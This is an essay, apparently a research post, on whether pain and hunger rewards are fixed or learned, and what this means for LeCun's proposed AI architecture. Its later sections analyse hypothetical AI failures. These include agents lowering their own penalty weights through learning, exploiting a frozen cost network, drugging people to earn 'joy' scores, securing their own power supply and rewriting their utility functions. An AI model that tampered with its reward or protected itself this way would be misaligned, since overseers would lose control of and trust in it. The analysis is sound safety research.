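Richard Stevenson, a psychologist at Macquarie University, and his coauthors Yeomans and Francis argue in *Human hunger as a memory process* (2023) that hunger depends on what people have learned their bodily sensations mean. In their account, a rumbling stomach is at first only a sensation. After many meals, it reminds the person that eating felt good in this state, and hunger is the resulting expectation that food will be good now.

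Stevenson (2024), in *The psychological basis of hunger and its dysfunctions*, distinguishes a specific hunger, such as wanting the chocolate cake in a shop window, from a general desire to eat. The specific hunger relies on memories of particular events, while the general desire relies on general knowledge about which times of day or sensations are reasons to eat.

Three observations support the argument. People differ in which sensations they take to mean hunger, as Stevenson, Hill and colleagues (2023) studied in *Interoceptive hunger, eating attitudes and beliefs*. Damage to memory can remove the experience of hunger, according to Stevenson, Yeomans and Francis. Hunger often appears long before the body runs short of energy, and Walker's experiments confirm this for the AgRP neurons of mice.

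None of these findings shows that hunger is entirely learned. People's stomachs differ as well as their histories, so they might report different sensations because they feel different things. The brain damage that removes memory may also impair other functions. Early hunger shows that forecasts influence the signal, but AgRP neurons also respond to injected ghrelin and to calories in the stomach without any forecast.

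Experiments that switch the neurons on directly are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that hunger is purely learned. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that switching them on raised the share of food trials that well-fed mice performed correctly from 22% to 65%. These mice had no familiar sensation of an empty stomach to interpret. However, they had eaten many meals before, so earlier learning could still have contributed, and a mouse cannot report whether it feels hungry or just restless.

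Stevenson's group has tried a more direct test in people. *Testing a learning-based account of interoceptive hunger using an illusory induction* describes an attempt to induce hunger by creating the illusion of a bodily hunger cue. But an illusory rumble could make people want to eat whether the link between rumbling and hunger is learned or built in. Teaching people that a neutral sensation, such as a faint vibration on the back, predicts a meal would be a better test, because nobody is born connecting it with food.

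The most plausible account combines both views. An unlearned signal makes an energy shortage unpleasant and drives a search for relief. People learn which sensations accompany the shortage, what will relieve it and when to expect it.

### How far learning can hold hunger down

Ancel Keys and his team studied 36 wartime conscientious objectors who volunteered to go hungry. After three months of normal meals, the researchers halved the men's food, and their weight eventually settled about 25% below where it began. Macmillan's *11.2 Hunger* reports that the men became obsessed with food, talking and daydreaming about it and collecting recipes. Their long experience of hunger did not free them from it, which suggests that people cannot simply learn to stop feeling hungry by expecting not to. However, nobody had taught the men a method for controlling hunger, so the study does not show that training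 would have been useless.

Bradford Lowell, a senior researcher on Walker's study, attributes the difficulty of dieting to AgRP neurons. In Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice* (2021), he says that dieters are "perpetually stuck with this aversive feeling". This is an inference from mice, but evidence about leptin supports it. Dieters who lose fat also lose leptin, which is one of the slow signals that restrain hunger.

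Fasting is harder to interpret. Some people who fast for several days report that their hunger fades. They may have learned to stop expecting meals, but fasting also changes the body's fuel and hormones, which could weaken the hunger signal without any learning. Behaviour is a poor guide here, because Walker's mice largely stopped looking for food while their AgRP activity stayed high. Their fast lasted only 14 hours, and a comparable human study would need to track hunger ratings and hormones over days.

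Drugs can suppress hunger more than cues that predict food have so far. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* found that drugs acting on the receptors for certain gut hormones quieten AgRP neurons in mice and make the mice eat less. These drugs act on the pathway that normally confirms that food has been eaten, whereas the sight of caged chocolate only predicts a meal.

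### Input, weight and rule

Of the six cases, the mouse experiments give the strongest evidence that a learned forecast can change the input to the reward function. A forecast of food lowers the current hunger signal as well as the expected future penalty, and a forecast of no food raises the signal. Crum's ghrelin result may show the same effect in humans, but the evidence is much weaker. Mealtime hunger and the amnesic patients' extra lunches mainly concern predictions about eating and its effects.

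This conclusion depends on treating AgRP activity as an input. If AgRP activity is the penalty itself, the same bodily need produces a smaller penalty when food is nearby, which looks like a new rule. But the penalty returns if the food stays out of reach, as it would under a fixed rule that uses both calories and forecasts of food. Reward would then come from a drop in the signalled need, which a forecast can briefly mimic.

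Hunger also changes the weight of food, and learning determines which foods this applies to. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* found that switching on AgRP neurons increased the dopamine response to food but not to a plastic tube. The increase was modest when mice first met a new chocolate-flavoured pellet and much larger once they were familiar with it.

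*Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* found that exposing young mice to the sensory qualities of fatty food altered the activity of their AgRP neurons in adulthood. This change persisted without continued exposure, so it resembles a rule change more than the effect of caged chocolate does. It could still be a lasting change in how strongly the smell and taste of fat affect the hunger neurons. To show that the rule itself had changed, researchers would have to hold AgRP activity at the same level before and after training and show that mice no longer tried to avoid that activity.

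## What the six human cases show together

In most of the six cases, learning changed a prediction or the signal that reaches the reward function. A change to the reward function itself is a serious possibility only for acquired tastes and long-term meditation. The effects in the table were measured on different scales and against different comparison groups, so they show roughly what each kind of learning can do, but not which method works best.

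| Case | Place of change best supported | Size of effect | Duration | Transfer to untrained stimuli | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pain relief | Prediction, which sometimes weakens the input | Heat ratings about 30% lower | A single visit in most human tests; a week in mice | From heat to pressure | Strong for lower ratings, moderate for the cause |
| Reappraisal of heat | Prediction | Like a change of 0.6 °C | While people follow the instruction | Not tested | Moderate |
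| Therapy for back pain | Prediction, perhaps also input | Two points out of 10 better than usual care at first, 0.67 later | Five years | Possibly to unpleasant sounds | Moderate, from one trial |
| Short mindfulness training | Input | Ratings about a third lower | During practice | From breathing practice to heat | Moderate |
| Long-term meditation | Prediction, perhaps weight or rule | Heat 3.6 points out of 20 less unpleasant | Outside practice too | Heat and electric shock, in separate studies | Weak |
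| Biofeedback | Input | Small or inconsistent | Brief, without the display | One sign, in a heat test | Weak |
| Liking for chilli | Prediction that the burn is safe, or a new rule | From unpleasant to pleasant | Years | Not to the eyes or to other pains | Strong for the liking, weak for the cause |
| Learned hunger | Input, through a prediction | Hunger-cell activity 37 to 54% lower in fasted mice | Minutes, unless calories follow | To a new food | Strong in mice, weak in people |

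Jhana is missing because its brain-imaging studies give no comparable measure of size.

Later experience keeps confirming several of the longest-lasting changes. Patients with back pain bend down and come to no harm, and chilli eaters find that their mouths are fine the next day. By contrast, the smell of food relieves a mouse's hunger only briefly if no meal follows. We would expect this pattern if learning mostly changes predictions, because a prediction can last as long as it keeps coming true. Placebo relief is a partial exception, because after several days of conditioning it can outlast people's belief in the treatment.

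### Control at will and change that nobody chose

People reappraise, meditate and practise with a brain scanner on purpose. But nobody decides to believe that a cream is a painkiller, and people learn from experience to feel hungry at the sight of food whether or not they want to. Back pain therapy combines deliberate and involuntary learning, because patients practise a new interpretation on purpose and after some weeks believe it without trying.

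The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks this difference affects how long a change lasts. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, he argues that deliberate reappraisal changes how a person feels about the thing in front of them but leaves its stored value unchanged. That would explain why therapies based on reappraisal take time, because they have to change the stored value through repeated experience. A belief the person did not set out to acquire can change the stored value at once. He adds that most adults need coaching to regulate their emotions well, and that young children can hardly do it at all.

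The contrast between imagining a warm blanket and recovering from back pain fits this view. Placebo effects fit it less well, because people's pain ratings quickly reversed when experimenters swapped the meanings of two signals. A belief may therefore outlast an act of imagination only because people usually have no reason to give it up.

People who can control a feeling at will mostly use that control to feel better, whereas experience can make people feel worse, as in nocebo pain. Deliberate control is therefore the greater threat to a useful pain system, but in the six cases it is mostly modest, brief or dependent on continued effort.

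### The case that basic reward is fixed

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Steven Byrnes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher who sees the brain as two interacting systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns from scratch during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired by genes and supplies the reward signals.

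Genes cannot specify in advance which brain cells will come to represent sweets or debts, so a hardwired circuit cannot directly read a thought about either. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes proposes that learned predictors translate between the two systems. When a person thinks of eating a sweet, hundreds or thousands of these predictors each estimate one signal that the steering subsystem might soon produce or receive, such as a sweet taste. Together, the estimates form a "scorecard" in a standard format that hardwired circuits can use.

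The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain and the body's energy, then uses a hardwired calculation to rate the thought as good or bad. A highly rated thought persists and can guide behaviour. If the rating is bad, another thought replaces it. The predictors learn by comparing their estimates with what happens next.

The hardwired calculation can also override a learned estimate of value, which is how Byrnes explains the rats' sudden appetite for salt. Their learned estimate of the lever's value was still negative, but another predictor signalled a salty taste, which the calculation rated as good while the body was short of sodium.

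In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes also uses the example of a large spider to explain why a reward function would need learned inputs. A hardwired circuit can detect a spider in view, but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only visible spiders produced a penalty, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would gradually learn that hidden spiders are nothing to worry about. Learned predictors solve this by letting the thought of a nearby spider produce a real penalty. They also give people some voluntary control over involuntary reactions. For example, Byrnes can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain.

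Byrnes presents this as a personal view, not the consensus in neuroscience. It fits the six cases well, but a theory with hundreds of learned inputs could also fit many other results.

Howard Fields, one of the researchers behind the 1978 naloxone experiment, proposed his Motivation-Decision model of pain in 2005. *How expectations influence pain* (2018) sets it out. In this model, pain often competes with another goal, such as eating or escaping from a predator, and the brain compares the costs and benefits, not necessarily consciously. If the other goal matters more, descending pathways weaken the pain signal in the spinal cord. If avoiding injury matters more, these pathways strengthen the signal and speed up escape from the source of harm. Placebo relief fits the model because the brain can treat expected relief as a reward.

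Fields and his colleagues studied this kind of conflict in rats that were drinking sugar water. A tone sounded soon after a rat began drinking, and painful heat followed the tone 30% of the time. The rats quickly learned to stop drinking at the tone, but after about seven sessions they ignored it. The researchers then gave some of the rats a nerve injury that causes lasting pain. These rats again stopped drinking at the tone when the water was only slightly sweet, but kept drinking when it was very sweet.

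One rule can explain the effect of the injury: a rat drinks when the value of the drink is greater than the penalty it assigns to the risk of heat. Suppose the weaker drink is worth 3, the sweeter one is worth 6, and the penalty is 2 for a healthy rat. The healthy rat will accept the risk for either drink. If the injury raises the penalty to 4, the rat will accept the risk only for the sweeter drink. However, the researchers measured drinking, so the experiment does not show that the heat itself hurt the trained rats any less.

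Some effects of prediction on pain need no training. In one experiment that Fields describes, a device heated the forearm to 48 °C, then to 49 °C for five seconds, and then returned to 48 °C. People felt much less pain at the end than people do when the temperature stays at 48 °C throughout. Fields suggests that the falling temperature signals that relief is coming. A weaker effect appeared when the extra heat was on the other arm, so changes in the heated skin cannot fully explain it. This supports the idea that evolution built the machinery that lets predictions change pain, and learning only adds new predictions.

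In *Pain*, the neuroscientist Ben Seymour explains why a decision about priorities might have to change the pain signal itself. Reflexes such as pulling a hand away depend on connections near the start of the pain pathway. Someone carrying a hot pan past a child needs to keep hold of it. To suppress the urge to let go, the brain may have to weaken the signal at the spinal cord, which also reduces the pain. Giving pain less weight would then weaken the signal that reaches the rest of the brain, so a change in the weight and a change in the signal are not always separate in the body.

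### The case that learning changes pleasure and pain themselves

Carruthers agrees that evolution fixed some basic rewards, but argues that beliefs can change how good or bad things feel. People enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour. Activity in the brain's reward circuits changes too, so the feeling itself probably changes, not just what people report.

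A choice can also change how much people like something. When people have to choose between two things they like equally, they tend to prefer the chosen one afterwards, and the effect can last three years. In one experiment, people saw two brief flashes and pressed a button, supposedly to make a subliminal choice between holiday destinations. Those told they had chosen Paris over London then liked Paris more, although they had made no real choice. Carruthers suggests that people infer from their supposed choice that Paris must be better, and that this belief changes how they feel about it.

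Carruthers explains these effects by the need to fit into a tribe. For most of human history, children had to learn which foods were safe, which animals were dangerous and which acts were forbidden. People who did not share the group's tastes and norms risked ridicule or exclusion. Learning all this from rewards and punishments would have been slow, so evolution may have favoured a mechanism that turns beliefs about what is good or bad into matching feelings. Placebo pain relief would be a by-product of this mechanism.

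This could help explain the liking for chilli. A child whose family plainly loves chilli has a reason to believe the burn is good, but the village dog that eats the leftovers has no such reason. Carruthers thinks the mechanism is probably unique to humans, which fits the rarity of chilli-loving animals, but acknowledges that the argument is speculative. Capuchin monkeys also tend to favour what they chose before, though Carruthers replies that they may only be following a rule about which food to pick, without liking it more.

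In *On the origin of the reward function*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2026) argues more directly that the reward function can learn. Rigoli distinguishes innate incentives, such as food and pain, from acquired ones, which people or animals come to value for their own sake. The main evidence is an experiment in which rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal after the researchers had given them a taste aversion to the sugar water.

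Rigoli concludes that the signal had become a reward in itself. The rats may instead have been using an old prediction of reward that they had not yet updated. Rigoli considers the objection that a stored prediction cannot be part of a reward function, but thinks this defines the term too strictly. The prediction account has some support, because such signals gradually stop motivating animals if no innate reward follows. However, Rigoli notes that a signal that no longer motivates animals in one place may still have value in another.

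Seymour describes an older finding that when food reliably follows a painful stimulus, an animal can stop reacting defensively to the stimulus and respond only as if food were coming. In Seymour's model, this apparent change from bad to good can happen while the pain itself stays bad, because the unpleasantness of pain combines its immediate badness with the value of whatever it predicts. If a shock is worth −4 and the food that follows is worth 7, the total is 3. The missing defensive reactions suggest that the pain signal also became weaker early in its path, which would be an input change.

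Rigoli's conclusion about innate incentives is more cautious than the argument about acquired ones. Experience can greatly change how much someone values food or dislikes pain, but is unlikely to eliminate either. The strongest evidence for learned reward therefore concerns things that people and animals come to value, while the assumption that reward is immutable is mainly about the basic drives.

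### One fixed rule with more inputs

Someone who believes that basic reward is fixed can answer every example in the same way. Suppose that heat at first produces a reward of −2 per unit:

r(heat) = −2 × heat

At a heat of 4, the reward is −8. The person then learns that this kind of heat is harmless, and the same heat produces only −4. The rule seems to have changed to:

r(heat) = −1 × heat

But belief can become a second input, which gives a single rule that was there all along:

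r(heat, belief) = −2 × heat, if the person believes the heat is harmful

r(heat, belief) = −1 × heat, if the person believes it is harmless

In this description, only the belief has changed. The description may well be correct, but being able to write it down is no evidence for it, because a fixed rule can be written to describe any change. Let H be everything that has happened to a person so far, and define r(heat, H) as whatever reward the heat produces after that history. This rule stays the same even if the person comes to love being burned. It fits every possible result, so it can't be used to predict which one will occur.

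*Reward Function Design* includes a similar argument about preferences, which Byrnes credits partly to the researcher Rohin Shah. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap back, and keeps doing this. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, they are getting exactly what they want, even though they seem to be wasting money. If preferences can cover whole sequences of events, any behaviour can perfectly satisfy some set of preferences.

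Someone who believes that reward is learned can also do the reverse, leaving belief out of the equation and saying that the rule for heat changed from −2 to −1. They could even say that a rat acquires a new rule for salt whenever its sodium runs low. Neither description changes what the person or the rat will do.

The claim that a rule is fixed can be tested when its supporters name the rule's inputs in advance and use them to predict something new. The rule for salt meets this standard, because its two inputs, expected taste and sodium level, are enough to predict the rats' sudden interest in the lever. To support r(heat, belief) in the same way, researchers could convince people that a heat they had learned was harmless had become dangerous, then check whether it immediately hurt as much as it did before they learned it was harmless.

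### What would give the dispute content

An agent's control over the rule's output depends partly on whether its own learning can change the added input. A rat cannot raise its sodium level by thinking, so the body still controls a rule that depends on sodium. Learning can more easily change a belief about harm, but evidence can change it too, and in Byrnes's account the learned predictors keep adjusting to what happens. A person who could choose their beliefs freely would have much more control over the rule's output, even if the rule never changed.

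It also matters how much belief can change the reward. If belief can raise a reward of −8 only to −5.6, matching the 30% reduction in the placebo study, a serious burn will still be very unpleasant. If belief can raise it to 0 or +3, the penalty no longer protects the skin. Most of the pain studies found partial relief, often from fairly mild pain, and Keys's hungry volunteers remained obsessed with food for months. Chilli is the clearest human case in which an unpleasant sensation becomes pleasant, but its burn is harmless, so it does not show that people could learn to enjoy real damage.

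Finally, a change may or may not reverse when the input does. The rats' interest in the salt lever reversed, and taste aversions tend to reverse too. Conditioned placebo relief can persist, but as a response to one particular treatment. If a person kept responding mildly to every kind of heat, in every setting, after all the relevant beliefs and habits had returned to normal, it would be reasonable to say their rule had changed. One could still describe the old experiences as a permanent extra input, but that would serve no purpose.

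By these standards, the evidence favours a mostly fixed set of basic drives with many learned inputs. Learning clearly changes how much discomfort people feel, so pain and hunger are not beyond its influence. But its effects are usually limited, and most of them reverse or depend on continued practice or on beliefs that remain true. Chilli and long-term meditation remain open cases because nobody has run the tests that could distinguish a lasting prediction from a new rule.

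### Drugs, injury and development

A rule that learning cannot change may still change in other ways. Rigoli notes that repeated drug use alters the nervous system and with it the value of the drug, producing tolerance and withdrawal. Nerve injury can make a light touch painful, and Fields reports that injured rats also lose some of their preference for sugar. Puberty makes new things rewarding without learning. Immutability in LeCun's sense also rules out modification from outside, so these changes count against calling animals' reward functions immutable, but they are not evidence that learning changes those functions.

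Learning can also be hard to identify when the body changes at the same time. An adult who likes a food they hated as a child has had more experience of it but has also grown up. A patient with chronic pain may have learned to fear movement while their nerves became more sensitive.

Learning can also lead a person to change their rewards by acting on their body. *Reward Function Design* gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict who takes the opioid blocker naltrexone. Byrnes describes such people as essentially editing their own reward function. The drug makes the change, but the person takes it because they have learned what addiction does. A person can therefore plan to change their reward function even if learning can't change it directly.

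### Is felt pain the reward signal?

The human studies mostly measured how much pain people reported, while an artificial agent's reward function produces a signal that the agent learns from. Comparing the two assumes that the pain people feel is the same as the signal they use to learn to avoid harm, or at least that the two change together.

In Seymour's model, pain is the internal signal that trains the brain to avoid harm, distinct from nociception. But the brain has several systems that learn from harm, and they may not all use the same signal. Reflexes and simple associations need a fast signal from early in the pathway, while conscious planning can use a slower one that reflects expectations and context. Seymour links conscious pain to this slower system. He argues that conscious pain must have some influence on learning, because people who remember an unpleasant experience will avoid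 repeating it if they can.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) uses "valence" for how good or bad a feeling is, and treats it as separate from the sensation, such as the heat and location of a burn. Valence does not have to be conscious. People can learn to like or dislike things from stimuli they did not consciously notice, and valence helps determine what reaches consciousness. A signal could therefore be bad enough to teach someone something without feeling bad.

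In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx draws a different distinction and proposes that reward signals are evidence about how valuable something is, much as light reaching the eye is evidence about how far away an object is. The mind tries to estimate this underlying value, so it can correct for a misleading signal. Someone may want a doughnut, read that it contains 600 calories and want it less. On this view, the underlying value never changes, and experience only improves or distorts the estimate.

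De Font-Reaulx also objects to accounts in which people learn new ultimate goals. Learning needs a standard for what counts as improvement, and if the ultimate goals supply that standard, it is hard to see what guided the learning of those goals. This is a good reason to think that some standard must exist before learning begins, but a weaker reason to think that it stays fixed for life, since an early standard could guide the learning of a later one. The theory also needs independent evidence of what the underlying value is, because a value that nobody can observe is easy to call constant however people's feelings change.

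A placebo could reduce felt pain without changing the teaching signal, which would fit the finding that the Neurologic Pain Signature hardly changed on average. Researchers could test this by having people learn which of two buttons leads to painful heat, with and without a placebo cream. If the cream weakens the teaching signal, people should take longer to learn to avoid the heat. If they rate the heat as milder but learn just as quickly, the cream has changed what they feel but not the signal that teaches them to avoid harm.

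## What a fixed reward function can hold steady in an artificial agent

Fixing an artificial agent's reward function settles only part of what determines its behaviour, because learning can still change the inputs, weights and forecasts, as it does in people.

### The case for a standard that never moves

Suppose LeCun's critic forecasts a cost of 6 and the cost turns out to be 8. With a fixed cost function, the only way to remove the error is to raise the forecast to 8. If the cost function could learn too, the cost could fall to 6 instead, or the forecast and the cost could both fall to 0 for every state. Either change would remove the error without teaching the agent anything about what harms it.

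Machine-learning researchers already have to prevent a similar failure. LeCun trains an encoder, which turns raw data such as video into a list of numbers, together with a predictor that forecasts those numbers. LeCun and Manyika discuss how this pair can "collapse", meaning that the encoder produces the same numbers whatever the input, which makes them easy to predict. To prevent this, researchers have to add another requirement, such as that the encoder keep as much information as possible.

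Slow drift would be harder to notice than collapse, because each revision would be judged against the version before it. If the penalty for hitting a bystander started at 10 and each revision cut it by 5%, no single cut would look serious, but the penalty would be only about 0.8 after 50 revisions. Engineers who had kept the original function would notice the change when they compared it with the current one.

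These are good reasons to keep some standard fixed, but LeCun's design fixes only the basic drives. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which summarises the architecture, places the influence of culture, norms and other people in the trainable critic. An agent could therefore stop following social norms while its aversion to heat stayed the same.

### LeCun's statements in 2025 and 2026

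LeCun has continued to defend built-in objectives. In August 2025 he responded to Geoffrey Hinton, who had urged researchers to give AI nurturing instincts like a mother's. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes LeCun's LinkedIn reply, in which he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". In LeCun's design, the architecture lets a system act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. He described these hardwired objectives and guardrails as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans".

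LeCun's two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives some of his simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compared the guardrails to the parental instincts that evolution hardwired, which as a side effect lead people to care for helpless animals of other species.

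In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said systems should be controllable and safe "by design", and contrasted this with fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to reduce unwanted behavior in language models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared AI's risks to those of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

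LeCun's statements in 2026 focused less on guardrails. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports his warning that an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions might be dangerous. In October, he told Fortune that recent incidents with rogue AI agents came from leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). The interview's headline was *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month, he said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

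None of these statements explains how to write the guardrails. In the 2022 equations, a guardrail is one term in a weighted sum, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. The 2025 version is stronger if "subject to guardrails" means that the planner must discard any plan that breaks one, whatever its benefits. Even then, the planner can reject a plan under a rule against running people over only if the agent's world model predicts that the plan will hit somebody, and the world model is learned.

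### Learned weights

The configurator sets the weight on each fixed drive, so the danger depends on how it learns. Suppose a kitchen robot has a heat penalty of 8 and a low-battery penalty of 3, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 11. A configurator that learned to reduce the total could bring it to 0 by setting both weights to 0, while the robot burned and its battery ran down.

A configurator that learned to finish tasks would probably do something less drastic, such as lowering the weight on heat whenever heat slowed the cooking. This would be harder to notice, because the robot would seem to be getting better at its job.

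Planning could also affect the weights indirectly. In LeCun's design, the configurator receives input from all the other modules, so a plan that makes a routine job look like an emergency might lead the configurator to reduce the weight on heat. The critic could then reinforce such plans, because it learns from recorded costs that already include the weights. If the weight on heat falls, the critic learns to forecast a low cost for whatever came before. An agent could thus learn to seek out situations that switch off its pain. Storing each ICᵢ separately, without its weight, would prevent this.

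*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture in which control signals generated inside the agent, called System M, switch it between learning from observation and learning from action. These signals select a way of learning rather than weight a drive, but a designer would still have to decide whether experience may change System M.

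### Learned representations

In LeCun's design, an encoder in the perception module turns raw data x, such as a camera image or thermometer reading, into a list of numbers, s = Enc(x), and the cost module computes IC(s). If the encoder keeps learning, the cost at time t is IC(Encₜ(x)), which can change for the same x even though IC stays fixed.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two models that store the same belief differently, one representing 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose a robot's fixed rule is "penalty = 10 × the first number", and the first number originally stood for the robot's confidence that a person was within reach of its arm. The table shows what happens if further training swaps the two numbers.

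| What the camera shows | Numbers before | Cost before | Numbers after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person within reach | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |
| An empty room | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 |

The robot can still detect whether somebody is there, but the unchanged rule now makes it prefer to swing its arm near people. A sudden swap is unlikely in practice. A slow shift in what each number stands for is more plausible, because the predictor can adapt to it and forecast just as well as before. Training of that kind does not keep the numbers' meanings consistent with a rule written earlier.

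The encoder could also learn to hide discomfort. LeCun makes every module differentiable, which means that the agent can calculate how a small change in any setting would change the cost. This calculation is called a gradient, and LeCun writes that it can pass back from the cost module through perception, for learning as well as planning. Suppose the encoder multiplies a heat reading of 4 by a setting w = 1, and the fixed rule charges 2 per unit, so the cost is 8. Raising w by 1 would add 2 × 4 = 8 to the cost. If each learning step moves w by 0.05 times this gradient in the direction that lowers the cost, w falls by 0.4 at a time:

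w: 1 → 0.6 → 0.2 → −0.2

cost: 8 → 4.8 → 1.6 → −1.6

After three steps the heat is pleasant. In the terms used for people, this is an input change, and it goes further than any the pain studies found. LeCun does not propose training the encoder this way, and a designer can prevent the change by stopping the gradient before it reaches perception. The encoder also has to support accurate predictions, and hiding the heat would make them less accurate. The slow shift in meaning is harder to prevent because it can happen without any incentive.

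### Inputs that the agent chooses

Even with fixed weights and a fixed encoder, an agent can look for situations that the rule scores wrongly. Steven Byrnes argues this in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), a criticism of LeCun's design. LeCun suggests that the cost should fall when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans, but he does not specify how to compute that. Byrnes guesses that people might watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is in pain or is praising the robot. Engineers would then train a neural network to reproduce the combined score, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

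The frozen network would be reliable only for scenes like those in its training. In Byrnes's example, the agent finds that films of happy people also lower its cost, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the picture, it comes across a strange texture to which the network assigns a very low cost, and it plays that film in a loop. The critic can also be wrong, because it has to forecast the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Because the agent searches for low costs, it is likely to find cases where the network or the critic mistakenly gives a low score.

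An accurate score can also reward terrible behavior. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds with a heroin drip, so that they thank it deliriously. The agent would score very highly for company, joy and praise, with no penalty for pain. Fixing the basic drives could also cause trouble, because an agent with a permanent aversion to an empty battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it.

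A reader objected that the module would receive the encoder's numbers instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the network err less often, but people would have to label numbers they could not easily interpret. The numbers would also keep changing as the encoder learned, and he was "confused about how this is supposed to work".

Byrnes's argument is a thought experiment based on one reading of LeCun's brief proposal. LeCun might build the module differently, and an agent with few options might never find a serious error in its score. The general point is still convincing, because an agent that plans searches for actions with the best score, which makes it more likely to find errors in the score than an agent that acts at random. Byrnes sees some promise in adding a penalty for unfamiliar situations, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning or inventing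 anything new.

People can influence their rewards without directly altering their brains. Another commenter on the post pointed out that people regulate their emotions, take drugs, and arrange not to hear about things that would make them feel guilty. A leader who forbids all reports of an atrocity can avoid feeling guilty without changing their sense of right and wrong. The commenter concluded that making a module physically immutable is not enough. Placebo relief and reappraisal support this conclusion, although their effects are mostly partial.

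### When an agent has no reason to change its own function

An agent that could edit its own code might also rewrite its reward function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would have a reason to do this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their "utility function" is equivalent to a reward function and assigns a number from 0 to 1 to what has happened so far.

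In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it wins 60% of games when it tries to win and 5% when it doesn't care. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | Function that judges the future | Player it expects after the switch | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching |
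|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its changed self | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent switches reward functions because it counts how satisfied it will be afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not realise that the switch will change how it plays, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not switch, because it foresees that it would then lose, and losing is bad according to its present function.

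Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved this for any number of steps. Suppose the agent is currently choosing the best action according to its original function, and consider a modification that would make it choose badly after some observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a probability above zero, so the modification lowers the expected score at least slightly, and the agent rejects it. The agent therefore still chooses well at the next step, where the same argument applies, and so on indefinitely. It may still make harmless changes, such as making its code run faster. Bill Hibbard had already reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that modify themselves only when they gain by it. The 2016 proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

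The proof holds only if the agent starts with the best possible policy, knows what each modification would do, and judges the results by its current function. Neither this function nor the agent's beliefs about the world can depend on the modifications. A learning robot would meet these conditions only approximately. The result covers only changes to the function, so the chess agent could still alter the program that reports the score, which is an input to the function.

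LeCun's planner partly resembles the realistic agent, because it imagines future states and scores them with its existing cost terms. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this general method an elegant solution to wireheading. If the planner also kept its present weights when scoring a plan, it would have no reason to lower the weight on heat before walking into a fire. But if its critic learned from costs recorded after the weights had changed, the planner would behave somewhat like the hedonistic agent.

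### Why pain relief falls outside the proof

The proof does not apply to a person who takes a painkiller, and taking one is not irrational. The person cares about the pain itself as well as the injury it signals, so stopping the pain is a success by their present standards. The chess agent's function is about winning, so making itself feel like a winner does not count as success. A person can also get relief by weakening the pain signal without changing the reward function, which the proof allows.

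Humans and animals also learn much without choosing to. A rat, for example, learns to dislike a taste without first comparing its present reward function with a future one.

People can nevertheless reason like the realistic agent. Most parents would refuse a pill that they believed would make them perfectly happy by making them stop caring about their children, because they would judge its effects by what they care about now. People thus protect some of their values from change while also trying to escape pain. A designer would want an artificial agent to protect its safety rules in the way these parents protect their concern for their children.

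### Protecting the function or letting people revise it

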